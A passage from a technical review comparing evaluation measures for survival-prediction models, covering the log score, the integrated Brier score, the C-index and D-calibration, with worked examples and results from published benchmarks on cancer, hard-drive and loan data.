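| 7 steps | 0.465 | 0.409 | 0.940 | 0.391 |
| 15 steps | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.637 | 0.391 |

SuMo-net's lead over Cox-Time shrinks from 0.178 to 0.007 as the smoothing gets wider, even though the Cox-Time curves do not change. The main results use three steps. Rindt and colleagues admit that comparing exact and approximate scores is "not ideal" and want future models to supply a density.

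Zobolas and colleagues instead connect the points of every curve with straight lines on the same set of dates. They simulated survival times from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the survival time is normal, with about 24% of patients censored. The table shows how the average log score depends on the number of dates:

| | 16 dates | 76 dates | 758 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, exact density | 1.500 | 1.503 | 1.501 |
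| True distribution, density from the curve | 1.581 | 1.517 | 1.501 |
| Fitted model of the correct type | 1.583 | 1.531 | 1.722 |
| Cox | 2.006 | 1.797 | 2.032 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 2.010 | 1.802 | 2.041 |
| Random survival forest | 2.500 | 2.936 | 3.073 |

Merging two intervals averages their densities. This worsens a forecast's score if the deaths mostly fall where its density was higher, as they do for the true distribution, and improves the score if its density peaks in the wrong places. The forest scores one point worse than Kaplan–Meier on the finest grid and half a point worse on the coarsest. Much of its penalty therefore comes from small irregularities in its curves, which few users of a forest would want to rely on.

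The correct model scores 0.002 worse than the truth with 16 dates, but 0.221 worse with 758. It has six parameters fitted to 1,000 patients, so by standard theory the gap should be only about 6/(2 × 1,000) = 0.003. The quality of the fit cannot depend that much on the grid, so most of the 0.221 is probably numerical error. Rounding the survival probabilities would have this effect, because on the finest grid they differ by only about 0.001 between neighbouring dates.

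Another remedy is to score the predicted probability of the interval in which the patient died. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, Yanagisawa trained networks with two such versions of the log score, and on two datasets they performed about equally well even with only eight intervals. According to Zobolas and colleagues, Yanagisawa recommends at least 16 to 32. An interval score doesn't need a density, but it can't detect errors inside an interval. With monthly intervals, for example, the misplaced deaths on the day of the operation would not worsen the score.

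### Near misses and units

The log score of an observed death depends only on the density the forecast gave to that moment. Suppose a patient dies in month 12, and two forecasts both gave that month a probability of 5%. The first split the remaining 95% evenly between months 11 and 13, while the second put it all on month 60. Both have a log score of 3.0, but the CRPS is 0.45 months for the first and 43 months for the second.

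Over many patients, the log score will usually penalize the forecast that concentrated deaths in month 60, because other patients will die at times to which it assigned almost no probability. But the log score does not reward a forecast for being close to the actual time of death. The CRPS does, so it is the better choice for someone who would be satisfied with a prediction that is off by a month.

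The log score is also hard to explain to a doctor or patient. Measuring time in months instead of years divides every density by 12, which adds log 12, or about 2.5, to the score of each observed death. Censoring also changes the score. In the example with constant hazards, the true distribution scores 1.0 without dropout and 0.5 with it. Zobolas and colleagues therefore advise comparing log scores only within a dataset, and using ranks to combine results from several datasets.

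Differences between models' scores can be interpreted. With complete data, an excess of 0.31 means that forecast A gave the actual event times, on geometric average, only e^(−0.31) ≈ 74% of the density that the true distribution gave them. This ratio does not depend on the unit of time.

### Does the log score pick the better model more often?

A's excess over the truth is larger by the log score (0.31) than by the IBS (0.033), but the log score is also noisier. The difference between A and the truth has a standard deviation across patients of 1.0 for the log score and 0.116 for the IBS. With 30 test patients, A scores better than the truth in about 3% of samples by the log score and 6% by the IBS, so the log score has only a modest advantage. Its advantage is much larger for B. With ten patients, B scores better than the truth by the IBS in roughly 3% of samples. By the log score, B does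 so only if all ten events fall within its range, which happens in fewer than one sample in 10,000.

The most direct comparison comes from another experiment by Zobolas and colleagues. They fitted nine models to the log-normal data, in which the survival curves of two treatment groups cross. The models ranged from one of the correct type to a Kaplan–Meier curve. They scored each model on 100 test sets of 1,000 patients, with 24% or 64% of patients censored, and compared the scores with the average absolute gap between the predicted and true curves.

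Both scores ranked the models in much the same order, and models with larger gaps mostly scored worse. The log score separated neighbouring models more clearly and varied less between test sets. The IBS values of similar models overlapped, and a few models close to the true distribution sometimes had better IBS values than the true distribution itself. With heavy censoring, two simplified log-normal models swapped ranks. The IBS ranked these two in the same order as the absolute gap, but the log score did not.

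This supports the log score, with reservations. Zobolas and colleagues report that every model scored worse than the truth on every large test set, and they count this in the log score's favour. But a model that is almost exactly right should sometimes beat the truth by chance, and the numerical penalty of about 0.2 for fitted models would prevent that. The roughness of the forest's curves also helps to separate the forest from the other models. Zobolas and colleagues found wider separation on eight real datasets too, but the true distributions there are unknown, so wider separation need not mean a more accurate ranking.

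In the earlier simulation with random Weibull forecasts, the log score, unlike the IBS, never significantly favoured the wrong forecasts, even with only ten test patients. Many of those forecasts were grossly wrong, and the log score penalises such errors most heavily.

On real data, the log score and the IBS agree only partly. Rindt and colleagues scored SuMo-net with many different settings on five datasets, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.69. On the largest dataset, with 2.6 million customer records, SuMo-net had the best log score of all the models, but its IBS of 0.130 was fourth among six, behind Cox-Time's 0.104.

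### Log loss averaged over time

The integrated log loss is a compromise. Like the Brier score, it judges the predicted probability that the patient is alive at t, but it replaces the squared error with a logarithm. With complete data, the loss at t is −log S(t) if the patient is alive and −log F(t) if not, and the integrated loss averages this over time. Graf and colleagues proposed it in 1999 together with the weighted Brier score, and both use the same censoring weights.

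The integrated log loss needs no density, so it can score step curves. It gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100% than the Brier score does. In the example of the five-year survivors, the model predicts 1.8% survival to year 6 when the truth is 1%. That error adds 0.0022 to the log loss at that date, while predicting 55% instead of 50% adds 0.0050. The error near 50% therefore adds 2.3 times as much as the error near 1%, compared with 39 times as much under the Brier score.

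Brief errors still add little to the loss unless the model was certain. If 5% of patients die on the first day and the model predicts 99% survival for the first month, the error adds only 0.0007 over 60 months. Predicting 100% survival would make the loss infinite. Forecast B has an infinite loss for the same reason, while forecast A scores 0.614, compared with 0.500 for the true distribution.

The drawback is that the score again depends on G. It is proper under the same conditions as the IBS. Rindt and colleagues tried to show by simulation that it fails when dropout depends on patients' characteristics, but their printed formula lacks the logarithm in the term for survivors. Their calculation seems to have the same mistake, because the scores they report at a single date, 0.085 and 0.122, are positive, and the logarithm of a probability cannot be. Their conclusion still holds, because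 wrong weights distort this score as they do the Brier score.

Rindt and colleagues suggest the integrated log loss as a substitute for the log score when a model has no density. In their comparison of SuMo-net settings, it had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the log score and 0.84 with the IBS. Few researchers use it, and Zobolas and colleagues found it in only two software packages.

### Putting weight on chosen dates

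The weighted CRPS multiplies the squared error at each time z by a weight w(z):

∫ [ F(z) − 1(y ≤ z) ]² w(z) dz

A time-weighted integrated Brier score is proper for any non-negative weight function fixed in advance (*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, 2016). It is strictly proper only if no period has a weight of zero. An analyst who cares about early deaths could give the first month of a 60-month horizon half of the weight. Missing the 5% who die on the first day would then add 0.00125 to the score, compared with 0.00004 under equal weights. Errors in all later months would count about half as much.

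The weight must depend on the date, not on the patient's outcome. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Suppose patients have a 20% chance of dying within a year, and an analyst gives the Brier scores of those who die four times the weight of the others. The deaths then have a total weight of 0.8, the same as the survivors, so a forecast of 50% gets the best expected score even though the true risk is 20%.

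Weighting the score to a single window can also penalize a forecast for errors about what happens before the window. Suppose a clinic wants to grade only the predictions for the second year, and a patient's true survival probabilities are 0.8 after one year and 0.5 after two. A forecast gives 0.7 and 0.4, so it has the right probability of death in the second year, 30%, and suppose it also has the right timing within that year. Its curve is still 0.1 too low throughout the second year because its probability of death in the first year was too high, so the weighted score penalizes it. This does not happen if the window has no end date, because the curve within the window then depends only on the predicted probabilities of death in the window.

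### Quantiles instead of dates

Because the CRPS is also a sum of quantile losses, an analyst can put the weights on quantile levels. Extra weight on the high levels increases the penalty for misjudging how long the longest-lived patients will survive. The times that receive the most weight then differ between patients. If Anna's predicted survival curve reaches 30% after three years and Ben's after two, extra weight on the 70% quantile falls mainly on year 3 for her and year 2 for him.

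That can be useful when prognoses vary widely. But each model predicts its own quantiles, so the dates also differ between models for the same patient. For this reason, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes quantile weights as generally less useful than weights on outcomes.

The quantile loss at a single level is easier to explain than any of the integrated scores because it is measured in months or years. It is proper, but it evaluates only one point on the curve. Jonkers and colleagues give a version for censored patients. That version depends on G and can't be used to evaluate quantiles beyond the end of follow-up, where high quantiles of survival time often lie.

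### Scoring on logarithmic time

Analysts can also calculate the usual CRPS on the logarithms of survival times. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes the general rule that weighting the CRPS by w(z) is equivalent to transforming the forecast and the outcome with a function whose slope is w. The slope of log t is 1/t, so using logarithms gives each time t a weight of 1/t.

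On a log time scale, errors count by ratio. Predicting with certainty that a patient will die after two months, when the patient dies after one, gives a CRPS of log 2 = 0.69. Predicting ten years with certainty for a patient who dies after five gives the same score, although on the ordinary scale that error is 60 times as large. Early errors therefore count for more, but an error of several years late in the follow-up can become almost negligible.

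The analyst also has to choose a starting time later than zero, because the weight 1/t is infinite at zero. On the logarithmic scale, the interval from one month to 60 months has a length of log 60 = 4.1. Starting at one day instead adds log 30 = 3.4, so the first month would get almost half of the total weight.

The log score doesn't require this choice. Changing the time scale multiplies every model's density at the moment of death by the same factor, so the differences between the models' exact log scores stay the same.

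### Why errors in time and rankings are not enough

Qi and colleagues show that the mean absolute error of the predicted median is a proper score, but many forecasts share the best expected score. If event times are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true distribution has a median of 0.5 and an expected error of 0.25. Forecast B and a forecast that the event will certainly happen at 0.5 have the same median, so they have the same expected error. Forecast A has an expected error of 0.29.

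Censoring makes even this one number hard to calculate. The simplest correction counts an error for a dropout only if the predicted death comes before the last contact, so predicting 100 years for everyone adds no error for the dropouts. Another correction estimates each dropout's time of death by adding the group's average remaining lifetime to the time of last contact. If the Kaplan–Meier curve falls in a straight line to zero over four years, a patient who leaves after two years is treated as dying at three years, with half the normal weight.

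Qi and colleagues prefer a "pseudo-observation", which measures how much a patient contributes to the group's estimated mean survival time. For N patients, it is N times the estimated mean with the patient included, minus (N − 1) times the estimated mean without them. In their tests on real patient data with artificial censoring, the error calculated from pseudo-observations often came closest to the true error, but it measures only the accuracy of the predicted median.

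The concordance index measures only how well the predictions rank patients, so a recalibration that preserves ranks, like that of Jain and colleagues, can improve the probabilities without improving the index. A version of the index that compares whole curves can even reward false ones. It counts a pair of patients as correctly ranked if, when one dies, that patient's predicted survival probability at that time is lower than that of the other, who is still alive.

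Rindt and colleagues exploit this in an example with two groups of patients who take turns, year by year, being at risk of death. Their false forecast always gives the lower survival probability to the group currently at risk. Its concordance is 0.749, compared with 0.541 for the true distribution, but its log score is worse, at 11.0 compared with 1.4.

The conflict also appears on real data. DeepHit, whose training partly rewards correct ranking, had the highest concordance on four of Rindt and colleagues' five datasets and the worst IBS on all five. Across the versions of SuMo-net, concordance had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the log score and 0.22 with the IBS. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) compared three tree models on several measures, including a form of the IBS. It could identify an unbeaten model in only about 30% of cases.

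### When proper scores disagree

Distributional scores, even strictly proper ones, can contradict each other just as completely. Suppose again that the event is equally likely at every moment of a year. The table includes A, the version of B with 1% spread over the whole year, and a third forecast. The third forecast divides the probability equally among twelve 30-day months, but puts 99% of each month's share on one day in the middle.

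| Forecast | Excess IBS | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 |
| A, events too late | 0.0333 | 0.31 |
| B with 1% spread over the year | 0.0327 | 2.5 |
| One main day each month | 0.0005 | 4.3 |

Both scores rank the true distribution first, but they rank every pair of wrong forecasts in opposite order. The last forecast gives the right probability for each quarter, so a hospital that plans its beds by the quarter could use it without any loss. Someone who needs the risk on a particular day would almost always get a figure that is wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

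## Do models with similar scores differ when judged as whole distributions?

The ties in earlier sections came from invented forecasts. Real models with similar IBS values also differ in calibration, sometimes widely. In most of the published comparisons, the IBS ranks the models in much the same order as a calibration measure does, but it doesn't show how large the differences in calibration are.

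### The comparison behind the 2018 critique

Haider and colleagues tested six models on eight medical datasets, which had 170 to 2,402 patients and censoring rates of 17% to 86%. The models were Kaplan–Meier, Cox, a random survival forest, a regularised Cox model (which shrinks the coefficients to avoid overfitting), a Weibull model (which allows only one family of curve shapes) and multi-task logistic regression (MTLR, which predicts survival over a series of time intervals).

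They split each dataset into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four. The IBS is the average over the five parts. For D-calibration, they pooled the predictions from all five and ran a single test, in which a p-value of at least 0.05 is a pass. These are the results for glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour), for gliomas in general and for a mixed group of cancer patients from northern Alberta:

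| Model | Glioblastoma: IBS | p-value | Glioma: IBS | p-value | Mixed cancers: IBS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.046 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 1.000 | 0.089 | 1.000 |
| Weibull | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| Cox | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| Regularised Cox | 0.040 | 0.447 | 0.021 | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| MTLR | 0.039 | 0.688 | 0.019 | 0.883 | 0.063 | 0.411 |
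| Random survival forest | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.000 |

On the glioblastoma data, the Weibull model, the two Cox models and MTLR all have integrated Brier scores between 0.039 and 0.041. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation of each model's score across parts of the data, which is 0.003 or 0.004. Yet only two of the four models pass the D-calibration test. The glioma data show the same pattern.

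### How strong is this evidence?

Two of the four failures are borderline. The Cox model's p-values of 0.046 and 0.049 are just below the cut-off, and slightly different data could have put them above it. Across all eight datasets, Haider and colleagues ran 38 tests on models other than Kaplan–Meier. Even if every model had been exactly right, about two would have failed by chance.

The comparison also gives the test an advantage over the score. Each glioblastoma p-value uses all 592 patients, but the standard deviation of the IBS describes scores from about 118 patients at a time. Haider and colleagues write that the four scores are well within one standard error of each other. Their figures, however, describe the spread as a standard deviation over the five parts. Dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of roughly 0.0013 to 0.0018, which is less than the largest difference, 0.002. (This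 is only approximate, because the models for the five parts share most of their training data.)

Small raw scores make the differences between models look smaller than they are. Compared with Kaplan–Meier, the Weibull model improves the score on the glioblastoma data by 11% and MTLR by 15%. On the glioma data, the Cox model improves it by 35% and MTLR by 44%.

The mixed cancer data are more convincing, because none of the test failures there is borderline. The Weibull model scores 0.065 and MTLR 0.063, and their C-indices are almost equal, at 0.755 and 0.757. But MTLR passes the test with a p-value of 0.411, while the Weibull model fails with a p-value that rounds to zero.

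These results are compatible. If MTLR's curves were exactly right, an excess score of 0.002 would correspond to an error of √0.002, or about 4.5 percentage points, throughout the follow-up. Curves that are 4.5 points too high put 14.5% of deaths in the top bin and 5.5% in the bottom one, instead of 10% in each. With the dataset's roughly 1,523 deaths and no censoring, the test statistic would average about 71, and a model fails at 16.9. An error of this kind does raise the IBS, but few readers would recognise it in a difference between 0.065 and 0.063.

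The D-calibration results are not the last word either. Haider and colleagues also tested fixed-time calibration at five dates. The regularised Cox model, which passes D-calibration on the glioma data, fails at all five. MTLR passes at all five on both the glioma and the glioblastoma data, and it has the lowest IBS on both. An analyst who simply chose the lowest IBS would therefore have picked the best-calibrated model. (Russell Greiner, one of the authors, also helped to develop MTLR.)

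### Failures that only one measure catches

The random survival forest is the clearest example of a failure that the IBS reveals. On the glioblastoma data it scores 0.059, worse than the Kaplan–Meier curve's 0.046. Haider and colleagues believe that the forest overfits when there are few patient characteristics to learn from. The Weibull model does even worse on two datasets with thousands of gene measurements, where it scores 0.254 and 0.295. Always predicting a survival probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

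Sorting all 38 results by both measures shows how often they disagree:

| | Passes D-calibration | Fails D-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Better IBS than Kaplan–Meier | 24 | 8 |
| Worse IBS than Kaplan–Meier | 2 | 4 |

Both results in the lower left cell come from the forest. It scores 0.047 on a rectal cancer dataset, where Kaplan–Meier scores 0.027, and 0.028 on a breast cancer dataset, where Kaplan–Meier scores 0.017. It passes D-calibration on both (p = 0.974 and 0.757), but the datasets contain only about 27 and 151 deaths, and censoring makes the bins look more even than they are.

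The eight results in the upper right cell all come from the three datasets in the first table, which have the most deaths (about 490, 615 and 1,523). So whether a model passes depends on the amount of data as well as on the model. The uninformative Kaplan–Meier curve passes on all eight datasets.

### Cancer models that combine images and genes

*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, an audit from April 2026, tested three newer neural networks, SurvPath, MCAT and MMP, which predict survival from microscope images of tumours combined with gene activity. The audit trained them on data from 1,004 breast cancer patients, 85% of whom were censored, and tested fixed-time calibration at the median time of death in each of five parts of the data.

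The audit also tried a repair called Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve that converts the predicted probabilities into better ones. The fit used only patients from the other four parts. The table shows the IBS and the number of parts in which each model failed the calibration test at the 0.05 level:

| Model | C-index | IBS before repair | Failures before | IBS after repair | Failures after |
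|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurvPath | 0.669 | 0.223 | 5 of 5 | 0.216 | 1 of 5 |
| MCAT | 0.645 | 0.311 | 5 of 5 | 0.219 | 2 of 5 |
| MMP | 0.598 | 0.120 | 4 of 5 | 0.127 | 3 of 5 |

MMP has the best IBS both before and after the repair. Before the repair, it has the fewest failures but ranks patients worst; afterwards, it has the most failures. SurvPath's failures fall from five to one, but its IBS improves by only 3%, so an analyst looking only at the IBS would see almost no benefit from the repair.

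The numbers are too noisy to support a firm ranking. Each part contains about 30 deaths, and in the audit's simulations with so few deaths, the test rejected 17% to 21% of perfectly calibrated models instead of 5%. One failure in five is therefore about what a perfectly calibrated model would produce. The IBS also varies between parts, with a standard deviation of 0.117 for SurvPath and 0.229 for MCAT. MMP's average leaves out one part because eight of that part's 30 deaths came after the predicted curves ended and its IBS was 3.81. An IBS above 1 is possible only if the weights are extreme or the software has extended the curves to impossible values, because the score averages squared errors of probabilities.

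The measures differed more clearly when the auditor shuffled SurvPath's predictions for one part of the data, so that each patient received a curve at random. The IBS rose from 0.158 to 0.175, and the fixed-time test rejected the shuffled curves (p = 0.0001), but D-calibration accepted them (p = 0.80).

The audit attributes the result to the networks' coarse curves, which take only four or five different values, and leaves D-calibration out of the main analysis for that reason. But smoother curves might also have passed. Shuffling leaves the average curve unchanged, so many of the individual errors cancel, and heavy censoring hides some of the remaining error.

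The audit then extended the fixed-time test to 11 model designs and five types of cancer. After a correction for the number of tests, 166 of 290 tests rejected calibration, far more than the roughly 58 expected at a false-alarm rate of 20%. Most of these models return only a risk score, so some of the miscalibration may come from the method used to turn the scores into curves. MCAT reached its highest C-index, 0.817, on brain tumours but failed the calibration test in all five parts of those data.

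The audit also cites SurvBoard (2025), a benchmark of 12 models on 28 cancer datasets that reported the C-index, the IBS and D-calibration. SurvBoard's main finding on calibration was that classical statistical models did better than deep learning models.

### Hard drives, loans and websites

In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt three published models from outside medicine whose original papers had reported only how well the models ranked cases. One predicts hard-drive failures, another predicts defaults on loans between private individuals, and the third predicts when people will stop using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Including variants, all seven models failed D-calibration.

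| Data | Model | C-index | Rank by IBS | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives | Cox, all measurements | 0.960 | 2 | 1.78 |
| Hard drives | Cox, fewer measurements | 0.962 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Loans | Cox | 0.656 | 2 | 1.92 |
| Loans | Boosted Cox | 0.650 | 1 | 3.26 |
| Stack Exchange | Forest, user behaviour | 0.779 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Stack Exchange | Forest, behaviour and content | 0.774 | 2 | 1.65 |
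| Stack Exchange | Forest, content of posts | 0.698 | 3 | 1.35 |

The IBS and the calibration error agree on the hard-drive models and on the best Stack Exchange model. They disagree on the loans, where the boosted model has the better IBS (0.481 compared with 0.547) but the larger calibration error.

That reversal is hard to interpret because both scores are about twice 0.25, the score of a constant forecast of 0.5. To score 0.48 without weights, a model would have to assign high probabilities to the wrong outcome for most loans, which does not fit a calibration error of 2 or 3 points. The censoring weights are a more likely cause. Da Silva and Alvares calculated the score with scikit-survival, which estimates the weights from the training data, and the training and test loans come from different periods.

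The models also treat loans repaid early as censored, although these loans can no longer default. This gives an estimated one-year default rate of 22.2%, compared with 20.0% when repayment is treated as a separate outcome. The same mistake would distort a Kaplan–Meier curve used as the reference for the IBS.

In the hard-drive data, the p-value makes the error look larger than it is. For the Cox model with all measurements, it is about 10⁻¹³⁶, mainly because the test covers 17,904 drives. The model predicts that 12.4% of them will fail within three years, and 14.5% did. Across five groups of drives, the average gap at three years was 2.5 percentage points, and an error of that size for every drive would add only 0.0006 to the Brier score. But neither number measures the error in the first year, which matters to an operator. Failures that year were 37% more common than predicted (4.3% of drives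 instead of 3.1%). The model was also trained on these drives, so its errors on new ones could be larger.

In the Stack Exchange results, the forest that uses the content of posts shows no sign of deteriorating between one year and three. Its Brier score improves on the Kaplan–Meier score by 13.5% at one year and 14.5% at three. The raw score alone would suggest that the later predictions are worse, because it rises from 0.163 to 0.194, but the Kaplan–Meier score also rises, from 0.189 to 0.226.

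### Does better calibration show up in the score?

Recalibration methods allow a cleaner comparison because they start from the same predictions. Jain and colleagues applied four of them to two neural-network Cox models of cancer progression, one based on pathology reports and the other on gene activity. Two of the methods are their own, one using only observed events and the other also using dropouts. The other two are CiPOT and an earlier correction called CSD.

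Their calibration measure starts from the same values as D-calibration but does without bins. It is the area between the cumulative distribution of those values and the straight line that an even spread would give. The results are averages over 100 runs:

| Method | Pathology: calibration error | Pathology: IBS | Genes: calibration error | Genes: IBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, with dropouts | 0.054 | 0.182 | 0.035 | 0.152 |
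| CiPOT | 0.063 | 0.184 | 0.036 | 0.154 |
| No recalibration | 0.067 | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0.154 |
| CSD | 0.072 | 0.185 | 0.048 | 0.155 |
| Jain and colleagues, observed events only | 0.076 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 0.156 |

Apart from ties, the IBS ranks the five versions in the same order as the calibration error does, for both models. But the relative differences in IBS can be much smaller. In the gene data, the worst version has twice the calibration error of the best, while its IBS is less than 3% higher.

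The order of the models can change with the measure, however. Jain and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew every event time. In one of the six settings, CSD had a slightly smaller calibration error than their method with dropouts, yet their method had the lower loss at all nine quantile levels they tested. This can happen because errors for different patients can cancel in the calibration measure but not in the quantile losses or the IBS.

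### How large a difference is more than noise?

Jain and colleagues report an IBS of 0.184 ± 0.007 for the pathology model before recalibration, where the margin is two standard errors over 100 runs. The standard deviation between single runs is therefore about 0.034, 17 times the 0.002 gained by recalibration. Someone who tested two methods once each, in different runs, would learn nothing from a difference of 0.002.

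Testing both models on the same patients removes most of this noise, because patients who are hard for any model to predict raise both scores. The comparison uses the difference between the two models' scores for each patient. The average of these differences is the difference in IBS, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error of that average.

For example, suppose the event is equally likely at every moment up to the horizon, and nobody drops out. One model is right, and the other predicts survival probabilities that are too high by a constant amount d (except at the very start, where the curve cannot exceed 1). The expected difference in IBS is d². The scores of the correct model have a standard deviation of 0.075 across patients, while the differences between the two models have a standard deviation of only 0.58d, which is 0.026 for an error of 4.5 points. The table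 shows how many test patients it takes before the expected difference equals two standard errors:

| Difference in IBS | Constant error (percentage points) | Same patients for both models | Separate patients for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 10.0 | 130 | 580 each |
| 0.005 | 7.1 | 270 | 2,000 each |
| 0.002 | 4.5 | 670 | 12,000 each |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 1,300 | 46,000 each |

Even with these numbers, the observed difference will be smaller than two standard errors in half of samples. For the difference to exceed two standard errors in four samples out of five, an analyst needs about twice as many patients.

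Censoring further increases the number of patients needed. In the breast cancer data of *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, the unequal weights reduced the effective number of patients to between 52% and 68% of the actual number. If the same reduction applied here, detecting a difference of 0.002 between models scored on the same patients would take 1,000 to 1,300 patients instead of 670. If one model's predictions are 4.5 points too high and another's are 4.5 points too low, the expected difference between their scores is zero, so no sample is large enough to separate them by score.

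Published tables rarely include the numbers needed for this calculation. Haider and colleagues report the average and spread of each model's scores, but not the spread of the differences between models, so readers can't tell from the tables whether MTLR's lead of 0.001 over the two Cox models on the glioblastoma data is real.

The same problem affects averages over many datasets, such as the 54 in the main benchmark of Kim and colleagues. Some datasets are much harder to predict than others, so each model's average can have a large standard error even if one model is consistently better. A model that scored slightly better than Cox on every dataset could have the same average and standard error as one that scored better on some and worse on others.

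Da Silva and Alvares used a better method to test whether the Stack Exchange forest improved on Kaplan–Meier more at three years than at one. They drew 1,000 random samples of users and scored both models on the same users each time. The improvement was one percentage point larger at three years, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.8 points, so the data do not show a real change.

### Errors that more patients do not remove

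A larger test set reduces chance variation but does not correct a wrong assumption about censoring. Da Silva and Alvares recalculated the hard-drive model's IBS assuming that drives leave the data for reasons related to their risk of failure. The score rose from 0.044 to 0.053 as they assumed a stronger link. It is impossible to tell from the data which value is right, and the range is wider than many of the differences between models in this section.

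Lillelund and colleagues studied the problem in simulations with known event times. They trained the same type of Cox model on about 10,000 simulated patients under five kinds of dropout, then scored it on complete data. The strength of the link between dropout and death is expressed as a rank correlation, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

| Dropout | C-index | IBS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.634 | 0.090 |
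| Depends on recorded characteristics | 0.634 | 0.084 |
| Linked to the time of death, 0.25 | 0.628 | 0.132 |
| Linked to the time of death, 0.50 | 0.618 | 0.199 |
| Linked to the time of death, 0.75 | 0.609 | 0.245 |

With the strongest link, the model still ranks patients almost as well as before, but its IBS nearly triples, to about the score of a constant 0.5 forecast. The IBS reflects damage to the probabilities that barely affects the C-index.

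This works only because the simulation supplies the true event times. Lillelund and colleagues also calculated the scores from the censored records, as a real study would have to. The stronger the link between dropout and death, the more those estimates differed from the true scores, and sometimes they improved while the model was getting worse. The error may also affect some models more than others. A model designed for dropout linked to death may make better predictions but not get a better score if the calculation assumes there is no such link.

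### What a critic of the score now recommends

The paper by Lillelund and colleagues appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Greiner is a co-author of both this paper and the 2018 critique, so the two are not independent judgements. The newer paper is more favourable to the IBS. It assesses seven measures against five criteria, and these are the ratings for three of them:

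| Criterion | IBS | D-calibration | Harrell's C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | Yes | No | No |
| Easy to interpret (rank among seven) | 6th | 4th | 2nd |
| Independent of how the model works | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sensitive to miscalibration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robust to censoring | Partly | No | No |

The IBS is the only one of the seven measures that does not fail any criterion outright. Its weakness is that it is hard to interpret, which was also the more convincing part of the 2018 critique. Only the log-likelihood ranks lower on interpretation, and the average error in predicted survival time ranks first because it is measured in days or months.

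Two of the ratings need qualification. The IBS is sensitive to miscalibration, but a yes-or-no rating does not show that a serious error may change the score by less than 0.001. The rating of D-calibration for censoring seems too harsh compared with that of the IBS, because dropout that depends on recorded characteristics can bias an IBS with Kaplan–Meier weights but does not make a true model's bins uneven.

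In their review of 92 papers, Lillelund and colleagues also judged whether each paper measured what it claimed to achieve and handled censoring properly. About 72% fell short on at least one of these criteria. The reviewers gave only a partial pass to one paper that claimed well-calibrated probabilities and reported the weighted Brier score, because it had no separate calibration measure such as D-calibration.

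Such judgements are partly subjective, and the review contains at least one mistake. Its main text criticises a paper by Zisser and Aran on a leukaemia model for reporting only the C-index, but its appendix lists the same paper as a study of kidney disease that also reported the average error in time. One such error hardly changes the 72%, but it is a reason to treat the figure as approximate.

They advise researchers who build a model for a particular use to choose a measure that fits that use, such as a ranking measure for allocating a scarce treatment or a calibration measure for decisions based on survival probabilities. Researchers who propose a general method should report at least one measure each of ranking, error and calibration. Everyone should state what they assume about censoring, and if dropout depends on patients' characteristics, the weights should depend on those characteristics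 too.

They also warn against relying only on measures of the full curve, because nobody observes the true curve and censoring often makes the tail unreliable. They recommend adding a few simpler quantities, such as the median survival time or the risk at a fixed date. Doctors who treat kidney disease, for example, usually act on a patient's two-year or five-year risk.
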